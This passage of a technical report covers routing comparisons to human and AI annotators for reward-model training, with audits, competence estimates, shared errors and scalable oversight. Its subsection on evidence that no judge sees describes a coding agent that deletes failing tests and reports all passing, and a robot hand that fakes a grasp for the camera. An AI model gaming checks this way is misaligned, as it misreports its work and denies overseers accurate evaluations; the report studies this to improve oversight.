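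The limit applies to the average over all accepted labels. If 80% of them are everyday questions with a 2.5% error rate and 20% are medical questions with a 40% error rate, the average is 10%. A team that cares about medical answers should therefore set a separate threshold for medicine, and setting it requires trusted medical comparisons. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labels per type of task were enough if the team chose the threshold using a lower confidence bound on accuracy instead of the measured accuracy. This cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to under 1%.

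AI judges' votes can determine how many people judge a pair, not just whether anyone does. For *CropReward* (2026), a dataset about how best to crop photographs, five AI judges voted on each of 106,995 pairs. If they were unanimous, two people judged the pair. If they disagreed, four or six people did, depending on how the votes split. People supplied every final label without seeing the AI votes, so they could still catch a mistake that all five AI judges made. This procedure would be too expensive for most medical comparisons, but a team could use the same idea to choose between one physician and three.

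### Auditing the labels nobody doubts

A team can estimate how many confident labels are wrong by using the kind of random sample suggested earlier for comparisons that only look easy. Every comparison should have some chance of being included in the sample.

The chances don't have to be equal. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 comparisons and is confident about 9,000 of them. The team audits 2% of the confident labels and 50% of the others:

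| Judge's label | Comparisons | Audited | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Unsure | 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 2 | 300 |

The judge's estimated error rate is 750 out of 10,000, or 7.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 23%, because the team audited so many of the hard cases. More than half the estimated errors are among the confident labels. The audit found only nine of these, so the true number of confident errors could be anywhere from about 200 to 850. A team worried about such errors should audit more than 2% of the confident labels.

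Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a more efficient version. It audits a comparison more often when the human answer is harder to predict, and it uses the AI judges' outputs on every comparison to make the estimate more precise. The estimate stays valid even if the judges are biased, because the team draws the sample at random with known probabilities. It also holds if the team checks the results after every answer and stops once they are precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within five points, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. A team that fixes its sample size in advance and checks the result only once needs fewer than 400 random labels for the same precision at 95% confidence, so the method mainly suits teams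 that monitor a judge continuously.

No sampling scheme can make up for inaccurate auditors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) lists valid human labels and known sampling probabilities among the conditions for an audit. If generalists share the AI judge's mistake, their audit will confirm it, so the router also has to choose who labels the audit sample.

An audit can also correct an overall result without correcting each label. Suppose an AI judge picks a new chatbot over the old one in 60% of comparisons. In the audit, the judge picks the new chatbot 90% of the time when people prefer it, and 30% of the time when they prefer the old one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a formula to correct for such errors when judging whether answers are correct. Applied here, the formula estimates that people prefer the new chatbot in (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30),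 or 50%, of comparisons, which means they prefer each chatbot equally often.

### When to refit the router

The threshold and the division of labor both depend on how the current judge compares with the current annotators, and small changes can make both outdated. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggested software improvements. Adding one sentence telling it to be more conservative raised its agreement with people from a κ of 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5, which came out during the project, reached 0.59.

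*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of audit items and rerunning the judge on it under certain conditions. A change in κ of 0.05 to 0.10 is a warning to investigate and perhaps recalibrate. By that standard, the one extra sentence would have triggered a warning. A rise in κ counts too, because people may be spending time on comparisons that the new judge could handle.

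To update HyPER for a new judge, a team could reuse the human labels in MultiPref, replace GPT-4's labels with the new judge's, and retrain the reward models. This can be cheap, since it would mostly require computing time.

A fixed set can't detect a change in the comparisons themselves. As training improves a chatbot, its outputs grow more alike and its mistakes harder to spot, so a threshold set on last month's outputs may accept too many errors. A team that alternates between labeling and training should draw a new random audit sample each round, and reset the threshold when the error rate among accepted labels exceeds the limit it chose.

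## What happens when competence estimates are wrong

A router's competence estimates determine which answers the team collects next. If the router overestimates an annotator, it sends them more questions, and their mistakes eventually show. But if it underestimates them, it stops sending them questions and gets no new evidence to correct the estimate. Some errors are harder to see because the annotators agree on the wrong answer, or because the reward model fits the data equally well with or without the error.

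### The best score is partly luck

Suppose 20 generalists are each right 75% of the time, and a team tests each of them on 20 gold questions. The top scorer will get 18.3 right on average, or about 91%. On 20 new questions, the same person will average 15.

Picking the top scorer does no harm in itself, since everyone in the pool is equally good, but believing their score can. Someone who was right 91% of the time would be as good as a majority vote of five generalists, so the team might replace the vote with this person's answers. Label accuracy would then fall from 90% to 75%. Using the 91% score on pairs with a reward gap of 1, the team would also estimate β at about 2.3, when the true value is 1.1.

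The spread of the scores can reveal a problem before any retest. If equally good annotators answer 20 questions each, their scores will have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points from luck alone. If the pool's scores vary no more than that, they are no evidence that any annotator is better than another. Longer tests reduce the effect of luck slowly. With 100 questions each, the top scorer would still appear to be right 83% of the time.

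The solution is to choose annotators with one set of gold questions and estimate their competence with a fresh set. Only the top scorers need the second test, so it costs much less than the first. Shrinking each score toward the group average also reduces the error.

### Annotators who are never asked again

A router that always picks the top scorer faces a multi-armed bandit problem and can settle on the wrong annotator. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time and a generalist 75%, and each answers five gold questions. The specialist has an 8% chance of getting three or fewer right. Say the specialist scores 60% and the generalist 80%. The router sends the next questions to the generalist, whose score moves toward 75% as they answer more gold questions. That is still above the specialist's 60%, so the specialist probably never gets another question.

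The opposite error corrects itself. If the generalist starts with a lucky 100% and the specialist with 80%, the generalist's score soon falls below 80%, and the router returns to the specialist.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a two-option example in which an algorithm that tries each option once, then always picks whichever has done better so far, gets stuck on the worse option a quarter of the time. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even when every option starts with many samples.

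Lock-in also distorts the team's records. Suppose 100 annotators are all right 80% of the time. The team drops anyone who scores below 70% on ten gold questions and gives everyone else 90 more. It will drop about 12 people, whose scores average 57%, while the other 88 average 80%. The average recorded score is then 77.5%, below everyone's true accuracy of 80%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that averages of data collected this way tend to be too low, and finds that the bias is worst for options with the fewest chances of being sampled again.

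This doesn't contradict the finding about lucky top scorers. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that an average can be too high when the analyst uses the data to decide which option to report. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. A team that wants to know how good its annotators are should therefore test a random sample of them, including people the router has stopped using.

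To correct wrong estimates, the router has to keep sending some questions to low scorers. The simplest way is to send a fixed share to annotators at random. If 5% of 10,000 comparisons go to random members of a pool of ten, each person gets about 50. Ranking annotators by the upper end of a confidence interval, instead of by their score, uses fewer extra questions. A specialist with three right out of five has a 95% interval that reaches 88%, while the interval for a generalist with 75 right out of 100 reaches only 82%, so the specialist gets the next question. If the specialist is a poor judge, the upper limit falls as answers come in, and the extra questions stop.

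Under either rule, an answer corrects the estimate only if the team can score it, so the exploratory questions should be gold questions or ones that other annotators also answer.

Exploration matters less in a large pool of similar people. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that always picking the option with the best results so far works very well when many options are nearly as good as the best, because the algorithm soon finds one of them. Wrongly passing over a few good annotators therefore does little harm on a team of 300 generalists, but passing over even one does much more on a team with only two cardiologists.

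### Errors that annotators share

Agreement-based scores overrate annotators who make the same mistake as most others. Suppose two generalists and a physician judge 100 medical comparisons, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. Both generalists always choose the longer answer, and the physician is always right. The generalists agree with each other on all 100 comparisons and with the physician on only 60, so the physician gets the lowest score.

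| | Average agreement with the other two | Dawid–Skene estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist A | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Generalist B | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Physician | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The router will now avoid the physician, and adding more generalists with the same habit will make the scores look even more certain.

Experts may also favor longer answers. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. They preferred the higher level 67% of the time. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker output to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Yang and colleagues stress that this may not be a bias, because thorough legal work tends to be longer.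 But a team that scored these lawyers by agreement could not tell whether it was rewarding legal judgment or a preference for long documents.

In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) consider judges whose scores depend on two hidden factors, quality and something irrelevant such as length. They prove that, in a simple version of this model, no number of such scores is enough to identify which factor is quality, because swapping the two would produce the same pattern of scores.

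Any method that works from scores alone therefore needs an extra assumption. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the factors that judges share and normally treats the strongest as quality. In the example above, that assumption is wrong because the strongest factor is length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption may fail.

VoirDire instead changes only the length, format or position of answers and has the same judges score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores shows what besides quality influences the judges, and VoirDire gives less weight to votes that change in this way. With panels of 20 small open-weight models, it picked the better answer on RewardBench 2 in 65.8% of cases, against 60.5% for the best alternative. It came slightly behind CARE on one of the 12 datasets.

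Rewriting finds only the biases that the team thinks to test. To test for mistakes of fact, the team can plant errors. For example, it can take a correct answer about a drug, change the dose to a wrong one, and ask annotators which version is better. The team gets a gold question without paying an expert to judge a new pair, and the question tests for the kind of mistake that generalists are likely to share.

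### AI judges that fail together

A simple formula shows how much information a panel of AI judges loses to shared errors. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel provides about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges a team adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven families, that labeled the logical relation between pairs of sentences. *SynthAVE* (2026), a shopping-data labeling project, applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

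| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five weaker models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's.

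The three leading models each scored 91–93% on RewardBench, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain some of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three judges that each scored 92% and whose real mistakes were independent would nearly always be marked wrong together on those pairs, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely change the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker models, whose own mistakes greatly outnumber any wrong labels.

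A larger effective number of judges doesn't guarantee better labels. The majority vote of the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number is more useful for deciding how much to trust a unanimous vote and whether another judge is worth its fee. In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt for the same model family added little, because errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

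One annotator who makes different mistakes from the rest can help a lot in correcting competence estimates. According to *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018), a single source whose errors are independent of the others' is usually enough to estimate every source's accuracy, provided the team knows which of the other sources are correlated. Wrong guesses about those correlations can make the results worse. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) found that results were very sensitive to the correlations users specified, even sensible ones, and recommends modeling only a few, if any.

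### When one subject shrinks against another

An error in β also changes the rewards. Let β be an annotator's true value and b the value the team assumes. By the choice formula, the log odds that the annotator picks the better output are β × gap. The reward model interprets the same log odds as b × estimated gap. Setting the two equal gives

estimated gap = (β / b) × true gap

If the true β is half the assumed one, every estimated gap is half its true size. This does little harm if it happens everywhere, because the outputs stay in the same order. It matters when each subject has its own annotator, because the gaps may then shrink in some subjects and not in others.

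Suppose the team assumes β = 3 for both the physician and the lawyer, but the lawyer's true value is 1.5, perhaps because the legal gold questions were easier than the team thought. On a legal pair with a true gap of 1, the lawyer is right 82% of the time. Because the reward model is fitted with β = 3, it assigns that pair a gap of only 0.5. Suppose also that a change to the chatbot would improve its legal answers by 1 and worsen its medical answers by 0.6. With equal numbers of legal and medical questions, the change is worth making, but the reward model scores it as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training will discourage it.

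The labels can't reveal the mistake, because they depend only on the product of β and the gap. Collecting more answers from the lawyer just makes the wrong estimate more precise. A reward model that uses the same features in both subjects can link the two scales, but it has to assume that a feature such as clarity is worth the same in both.

### Designing the overlap

Having the same generalists judge some comparisons in both subjects can expose the error. On medical pairs with a gap of 1, the physician is right 95% of the time and the generalists 73%, so the physician's log odds of being right are three times theirs. On legal pairs with the same gap, the lawyer is right 82% of the time and the generalists again 73%, so the ratio of log odds is 1.5. If the generalists are equally competent in both subjects, the lawyer's β must be half the physician's. With 200 legal answers each from the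 lawyer and the generalists, the 95% interval for the lawyer's ratio would run from about 1.0 to 2.2, which excludes the physician's ratio of 3.

This conclusion depends on the generalists. If their β were 1 in medicine but only 0.5 in law, the ratio would be 3 in both subjects, and the team would see nothing wrong. Overlap within a subject can only compare annotators with one another. To compare the subjects, the team needs something that has the same meaning in both:

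| Design | What it reveals | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists in one subject answer the same comparisons | Which specialist has the higher β | Their errors are independent |
| The same generalists answer 5% of the comparisons in every subject | How specialists compare across subjects | Generalists are equally competent in each |
| Annotators say how much they would pay for the better answer | The size of the gaps | Money means the same to annotators in each subject |
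| One panel judges whether a legal or a medical improvement is larger | The relative size of gaps in the two subjects | The panel understands both improvements |

The second design is cheap, since the 500 extra answers it needs in a project with 10,000 comparisons cost $500 at the generalist's $1 fee. The last two designs measure the gaps more directly, so a team that relies on trade-offs between subjects should use at least one of them as a check.

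*Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) points out that a reliable annotator scored by agreement with their partners will look unreliable if most of those partners are unreliable. Assigning partners at random, and changing them often, prevents anyone's score from depending on a few partners.

### When the choice formula itself is wrong

An annotator's choices may not follow the formula for any β. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much errors in the human model affect reward inference. They studied demonstrations, in which a person performs a task, rather than comparisons.

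Their first theorem shows that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, behavior that differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount can lead to badly wrong rewards. But the proof uses an artificial person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

Their second theorem rules out such cases. It assumes that the log probability of each choice, as a function of the reward weights, curves downward by at least some amount c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate can't make them switch to vanilla. Then

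expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

where the divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. In simulated navigation tasks and a moon-landing game, including one version based on ten people's play, small divergences did lead to small reward errors.

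For a comparison, the curvature with respect to the gap is the Fisher information of the answer, β²p(1 − p), so the limit is loose for annotators who almost never err. It is also not reassuring when most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, because the divergence is then large.

Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of a bias can be good enough. For example, modeling people as short-sighted often gave much better results than treating their mistakes as random, even when the assumed degree of short-sightedness was wrong.

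### Is it worse to overrate or underrate?

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator picks the worse of two outputs whose true rewards differ by 2. Under the true rewards, this mistake has a 12% chance if the learner assumes β = 1 but a 0.25% chance if it assumes β = 3, so the higher β makes the mistake count far more heavily against the true rewards. If the annotator never errs, the true rewards fit the answers as well as any others do, whatever β the learner assumes. A low β then only makes the learner less confident than it could be.

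The simulations used small grid worlds and only five answers to learn each reward function. A learner that assumed the default of β = 1 did much worse than one with a fitted β when the simulated people were noisier than this, but only slightly worse when they were more accurate. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult, but not with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

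These experiments gave the learner one person at a time. A router also uses β to decide whom to ask, so an estimate that is too low can lead to lock-in. The same researchers also let the learner choose between kinds of feedback. In one case, the default β was too low for comparisons, the most accurate kind, and having the right β mattered most for choosing questions. When the defaults were all too high, it mattered most for interpreting the answers.

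A team can follow both lessons by using the upper end of an annotator's confidence interval to decide whom to try, and an estimate somewhat below the middle of the interval to interpret the answers. It should lower the estimate by the same proportion in every subject. If the team cut β more in law than in medicine because it had less legal data, it would inflate the legal gaps.

### A test with wrong βs

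Liu and colleagues tested how well their method of choosing questions and annotators withstands errors in β. They drew the true values at random between 0 and 2, then gave the selection algorithm those values plus a random error between 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 0 and 3. The quality of the final choices stayed stable in all three cases.

Among the simulation's 20 annotators, the one with the highest β was nearly always the best choice. Even with the largest estimation errors, the annotator with the highest estimated β in a subject has a true β averaging about 1.66, compared with 1.90 for the actual best annotator and 1 for a random choice.

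The researchers added only positive errors, so no annotator's β was too low. The errors were also random, so the test didn't include errors shared by one kind of annotator or by everyone in one subject. The researchers used the wrong βs only to choose questions and annotators, so the test doesn't cover the shrinking of one subject against another, which happens when a reward model learns from the answers using the wrong βs. Lock-in couldn't occur either, because the algorithm did not learn the βs from the annotators' answers. The result suggests that a team can tolerate noisy estimates when it chooses whom to ask, but it provides little evidence about systematic errors.

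### Drift

The fatigue and other changes that Herde and colleagues describe are hard to see in a lifetime average. Suppose an annotator has answered 400 gold questions with 90% accuracy and then slips to 75%. After 100 more gold questions, their lifetime average is still 87%.

A score based on the last 50 gold questions would be about 75%. If the team investigates anyone whose score falls below 80%, it will catch this person about three times in four and wrongly flag someone whose accuracy is still 90% about once in 100 checks. A shorter window reacts faster but is more affected by luck.

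A falling score can also mean that the chatbot has improved and the comparisons have become closer. A physician with β = 3 is right 95% of the time at a gap of 1 but only 82% at 0.5. If everyone's score falls, the questions have probably become harder, but if only one person's score falls, that person has probably changed. The team should replace gold questions regularly, since annotators may recognize old ones.

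### Groups that drop out

A small difference in scores can exclude a whole social group. Suppose two groups of annotators are equally competent, and each person is right 85% of the time by their own group's understanding of the instructions. On 10% of the questions, the groups understand the instructions differently, and the answer key follows the larger group. Members of the smaller group will then score 78% instead of 85%. A router that always picks the highest scorer will send them almost no queries.

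The other failures make this worse. Agreement scores penalize people who differ from the majority. Pooling pulls a skilled person's estimate toward a low group average, and lock-in prevents later answers from correcting it. When a team routes questions to groups instead of individuals, as Liu and colleagues did with PRISM, a low β affects every member of the group.

The team can check whether competence estimates underrate a group of annotators by comparing the group's share of the questions in a subject with its share of the qualified annotators. If its share of the questions is much smaller, the team should check whether the group also scores low on purely factual questions. If its scores are low only where the instructions leave room for interpretation, the answer key or the instructions need fixing, and members of the group should help review both.

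A guaranteed minimum share keeps new evidence coming in while the team investigates. Sending 10% of the questions to people who score seven points lower reduces average accuracy by only 0.7 points, even if the lower scores are correct.

### A monitoring checklist

The thresholds below are starting points, which a team should adjust to its own budget and error rates.

| When | What to check | When to act |
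|---|---|---|
| Before relying on a top scorer | Score on fresh gold questions | Always replace the old score with the new one |
| Every week | Score on each annotator's last 50 gold questions | It is ten points below the annotator's usual level |
| Every month | Date and number of each annotator's scored answers | Someone with a low score has fewer than 20, or none in the past month |
| Every month | Each group's share of questions, by subject | It is less than half the group's share of qualified annotators |
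| Every labeling round | Pairs with planted errors | Annotators who agree with one another miss the same errors |
| Every labeling round | Accuracy of unanimous answers in the audit | It is well below the figure for independent errors (96% for three people who are each right 75% of the time) |
| Before training on several subjects | Specialists' log odds compared with those of the shared generalists | The ratios don't match the βs the team has assumed |
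| When adding an AI judge | Effective number of judges | It barely rises |

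## Routing in the oversight of systems that outperform their judges

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors can't easily judge without help. The UK's AI Security Institute describes these as tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. Routing helps when the limit is expertise, provided that some annotator has the expertise needed.

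In the earlier example with five kinds of annotator, picking one at random gives the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 87% for the best single annotator and 95% for perfect routing. A chatbot can know more overall than any one person and still know less about each subject than the right specialist. Routing can therefore keep such a system under competent supervision for longer than any single judge could.

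### Specialists in current practice

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, matches graders to tasks by occupation. For 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of finished work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which at $90 an hour would cost at least twelve times the physician's fee in the earlier examples.

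Two of these experts agreed 71% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about 82% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Under the same assumptions, the grader was right about 75% of the time, nearly eight points less often than the experts. The gap in agreement is smaller than the gap in accuracy because the experts used for comparison also make errors.

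The 71% figure doesn't measure how much matching by occupation helped. To measure that, a team would have to give the same comparisons to graders from other occupations.

Specialist pools for science, code and languages other than English supplied 54% of the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, an Nvidia dataset. Annotators agreed about equally well in the science and general subsets, but only after the researchers had removed the answers that differed most. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, roughly ten points above the previous best. The dataset was also large and varied, so the specialists' contribution can't be isolated from that score. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models. This suggests that specialists' work is worth paying for, but it doesn't establish how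 much of its value lies in comparisons.

### The ceiling

Routing picks the best available annotator for each question but doesn't make that annotator any better. If the best annotator for one kind of question is right 65% of the time, even a perfect router's labels for that kind will be 65% accurate. Voting or training on many labels can average out random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that the best annotators share.

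The advantage of routing also shrinks as questions get harder for everyone. At a reward gap of 1, the physician (β = 3) is 22 points more accurate than a generalist (β = 1). If a chatbot's medical answers become so hard to judge that both βs fall to a tenth, the physician is right 57% of the time and the generalist 52%, an advantage of only five points. If annotators' errors were independent, reaching 90% accuracy by majority vote would then take about 70 physicians or 660 generalists.

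*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes tasks too difficult for any human to judge from tasks that a few people can judge, but not as fast as models produce outputs. Routing is useful for the second kind because it saves those few people's time for the questions that need them.

### Questions that nobody can judge reliably

Research proposals may already be close to the limit of what people can judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to rate 135 proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

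Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterward across all confidence levels. Among judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%, but this rests on only 65 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

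Keeping only confident judgments is a crude form of routing, because it relies on whoever thinks they know the answer. Here it left out more than four-fifths of the comparisons.

Low agreement doesn't prove that nobody is competent. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. The last column lists possible ways to resolve each kind.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Possible remedy |
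|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Narrower specialists, or running the experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | An agreed standard |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Narrower specialists |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer proposals |
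| Unclear how far the proposal should answer its prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

Better routing would probably have helped with the 9% and perhaps with some of the 23%. Baig and colleagues recommend organizing data collection around researchers' narrower areas of expertise, but they haven't tested this.

They then built a benchmark from 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time. The other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs.

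A team that routes research proposals should therefore not assume that the strongest general-purpose model is a competent judge of them.

Some of the models' errors may be easy to fix. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used very few tokens. Both might judge better with more time, which GDPval's graders had.

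### Comparisons that span subjects

No single specialist can judge the whole answer to the earlier question about a hospital's liability for a software fault in an infusion pump. A team can instead ask the physician, the lawyer and the engineer to judge one part each, but it then has to combine their verdicts.

Counting votes can give the wrong result. Suppose the first answer is better by 3 points on medicine and worse by 1 point each on law and engineering. It is better by 1 point overall, but two of the three specialists will prefer the other answer.

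Asking each specialist how much better their part is would fix this if they all used the scale in the same way, but HelpSteer3's annotator pools did not. One vendor's annotators, who rated the general, science and code subsets, mostly gave clear verdicts. A second vendor's annotators, who rated the other languages, gave more ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the prompts may have been easier. If a team added up such ratings, the pool that gave stronger ratings would have more influence.

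Even with a common scale, someone has to decide how much each part counts. In TASTE, 21% of disagreements were about how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty, and even perfect specialists would not have removed them.

Splitting also hides flaws in how the parts depend on each other. The chatbot's legal argument might depend on the pump having recorded each dose. The lawyer finds the argument sound, and the engineer, who knows that the pump keeps no such record, never reads the legal part. A team can reduce this risk by having each specialist list the facts their verdict depends on, and sending each fact to the person who can check it. One person should then judge the whole answer using these notes.

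The problem also arises when the two outputs belong to different subjects. If a user asks about a back injury at work, one chatbot might suggest exercises while another explains how to claim compensation. Even if each output alone falls within some annotator's specialty, there may be no annotator who can compare the two. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call comparisons outside every annotator's expertise "inter-domain queries".

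A team could instead have a specialist in each output's subject score that output, then compare the scores. TASTE provides a rough estimate of how much this lowers agreement between judges. When the same researcher had scored both proposals, their preference matched a confident colleague's 68% of the time. Agreement was 64% for pairs of proposals from different prompts, where the two scores usually came from different researchers. On pairs that the colleague had scored at least two points apart, the figures were 83% and 79%. The drop seems small, but the samples were also small, and the two sets contained different pairs.

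### Evidence that no judge sees

Expertise doesn't help if the judges can't see the relevant evidence. Suppose two coding agents try to repair a billing program. One reports that two tests still fail. The other deletes the failing tests and reports that every test passes. Judges who see only the reports will prefer the second agent.

An annotator chooses by the apparent gap, so a higher β can make the labels worse. If the second agent's work looks better by 1 but is worse by 1, a programmer with β = 3 picks the wrong one 95% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a guesser picks it half the time. Routing this comparison to the judge with the highest β therefore makes a wrong label most likely.

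Experienced programmers may do better because they know what can be missing from a suspiciously clean report and will ask for the test files. Otherwise, the team has to provide more evidence or choose a judge who can run the code. Access then matters more than expertise, and a router should record both for each judge.

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. More generally, a system trained with a fixed assignment of judges may learn to exploit those judges' weaknesses.

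### The circularity of measuring competence

To route queries to competent annotators, a team has to measure their competence against answers it already trusts. Those answers are easiest to get on questions that people can judge well. On questions where a system outperforms its judges, the team may have no such answers, and so no way to tell which judge to trust.

TASTE has this problem because its labels are researchers' opinions. If the researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A model that was always right would then match only about 87% of the labels, and one that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. But if the researchers shared a misconception about which research works, they could agree just as often and be wrong far more often. A model that disagreed with them might then be the better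 judge, but no one could tell that from its benchmark score.

There are four main ways to get around the missing answer key, and each works only under certain conditions.

#### Planted errors

Making gold questions by planting errors, as described earlier, also works on outputs that nobody fully understands, because the original is better than the altered version even if both contain other errors.

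Testing judges with planted errors is better at ruling them out than at qualifying them. A physician who misses a tenfold dosing error should not judge drug advice, but one who catches it may still miss a subtle mistake in a treatment plan that a more capable system designed. People can plant only errors they can think of, which are probably easier to catch. They also need to know enough to be sure that their change made the output worse.

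#### Outcomes known later

Some questions can eventually be checked against real outcomes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored AI models on eight research tasks in which the model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. It compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

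This result didn't require trusting an expert's opinion. But TasteVal measures how well a model designs experiments for a given problem, while the task in TASTE is to pick the better of two proposals, so a strong score on one doesn't establish competence at the other.

Proxies for success take fewer resources than experiments but can reward the wrong thing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure would count an excellent idea that nobody pursued as a miss. *TastyBench* (2025) used how quickly papers gathered citations, a proxy its authors suspect is flawed. A router that relied on either measure might select judges good at predicting what other researchers will do.

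Testing the proposals directly would be expensive. The human-written proposals that TASTE was based on each had a computing budget of $15,000 a month for four months. On that budget, running all 50 proposals in the benchmark could cost $3 million, not counting researchers' pay. The results would arrive months after the team needed them, although the team could still use them to choose judges for later questions.

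#### Experts held back as graders

A team can also test its oversight method on questions that experts can answer. For medical comparisons, for example, it can exclude physicians from the router's pool of annotators, have generalists and AI judges label the comparisons, and then check those labels against the physicians' answers. This is called sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. If routing among the non-experts recovers most of the physicians' answers, the method may also work when no expert is available.

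An answer key written by experts can measure the accuracy of non-experts but not of the experts themselves, and the experts' errors make the test less precise. If the key is right 82% of the time, as GDPval's experts might be, telling an 80% accurate annotator from a 90% accurate one takes about 750 questions each, instead of the 200 needed with a perfect key. At an hour per question, experts would need 750 hours to create the key.

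The method also has to work across the gap between experts and systems that outperform them. Generalists might recover physicians' answers by looking up facts that physicians know, but looking up facts wouldn't help physicians judge a treatment based on biology that no human understands.

#### Extrapolation from easier questions

The last option is to measure competence at several levels of difficulty and project the trend. Suppose a team has trusted answers to medical questions at three levels and gets the accuracies below. The final column extends the trend linearly on the log-odds scale.

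| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 95% | 92% | 86% | 78% |
| Generalists | 90% | 80% | 65% | 46% |

The team should first check that the trend holds on questions with known answers. Projecting from the easy and medium questions gives 87% and 64% for the hard ones, close to the measured 86% and 65%. The projection for the hardest questions suggests that the physician will still be useful but the generalists will not.

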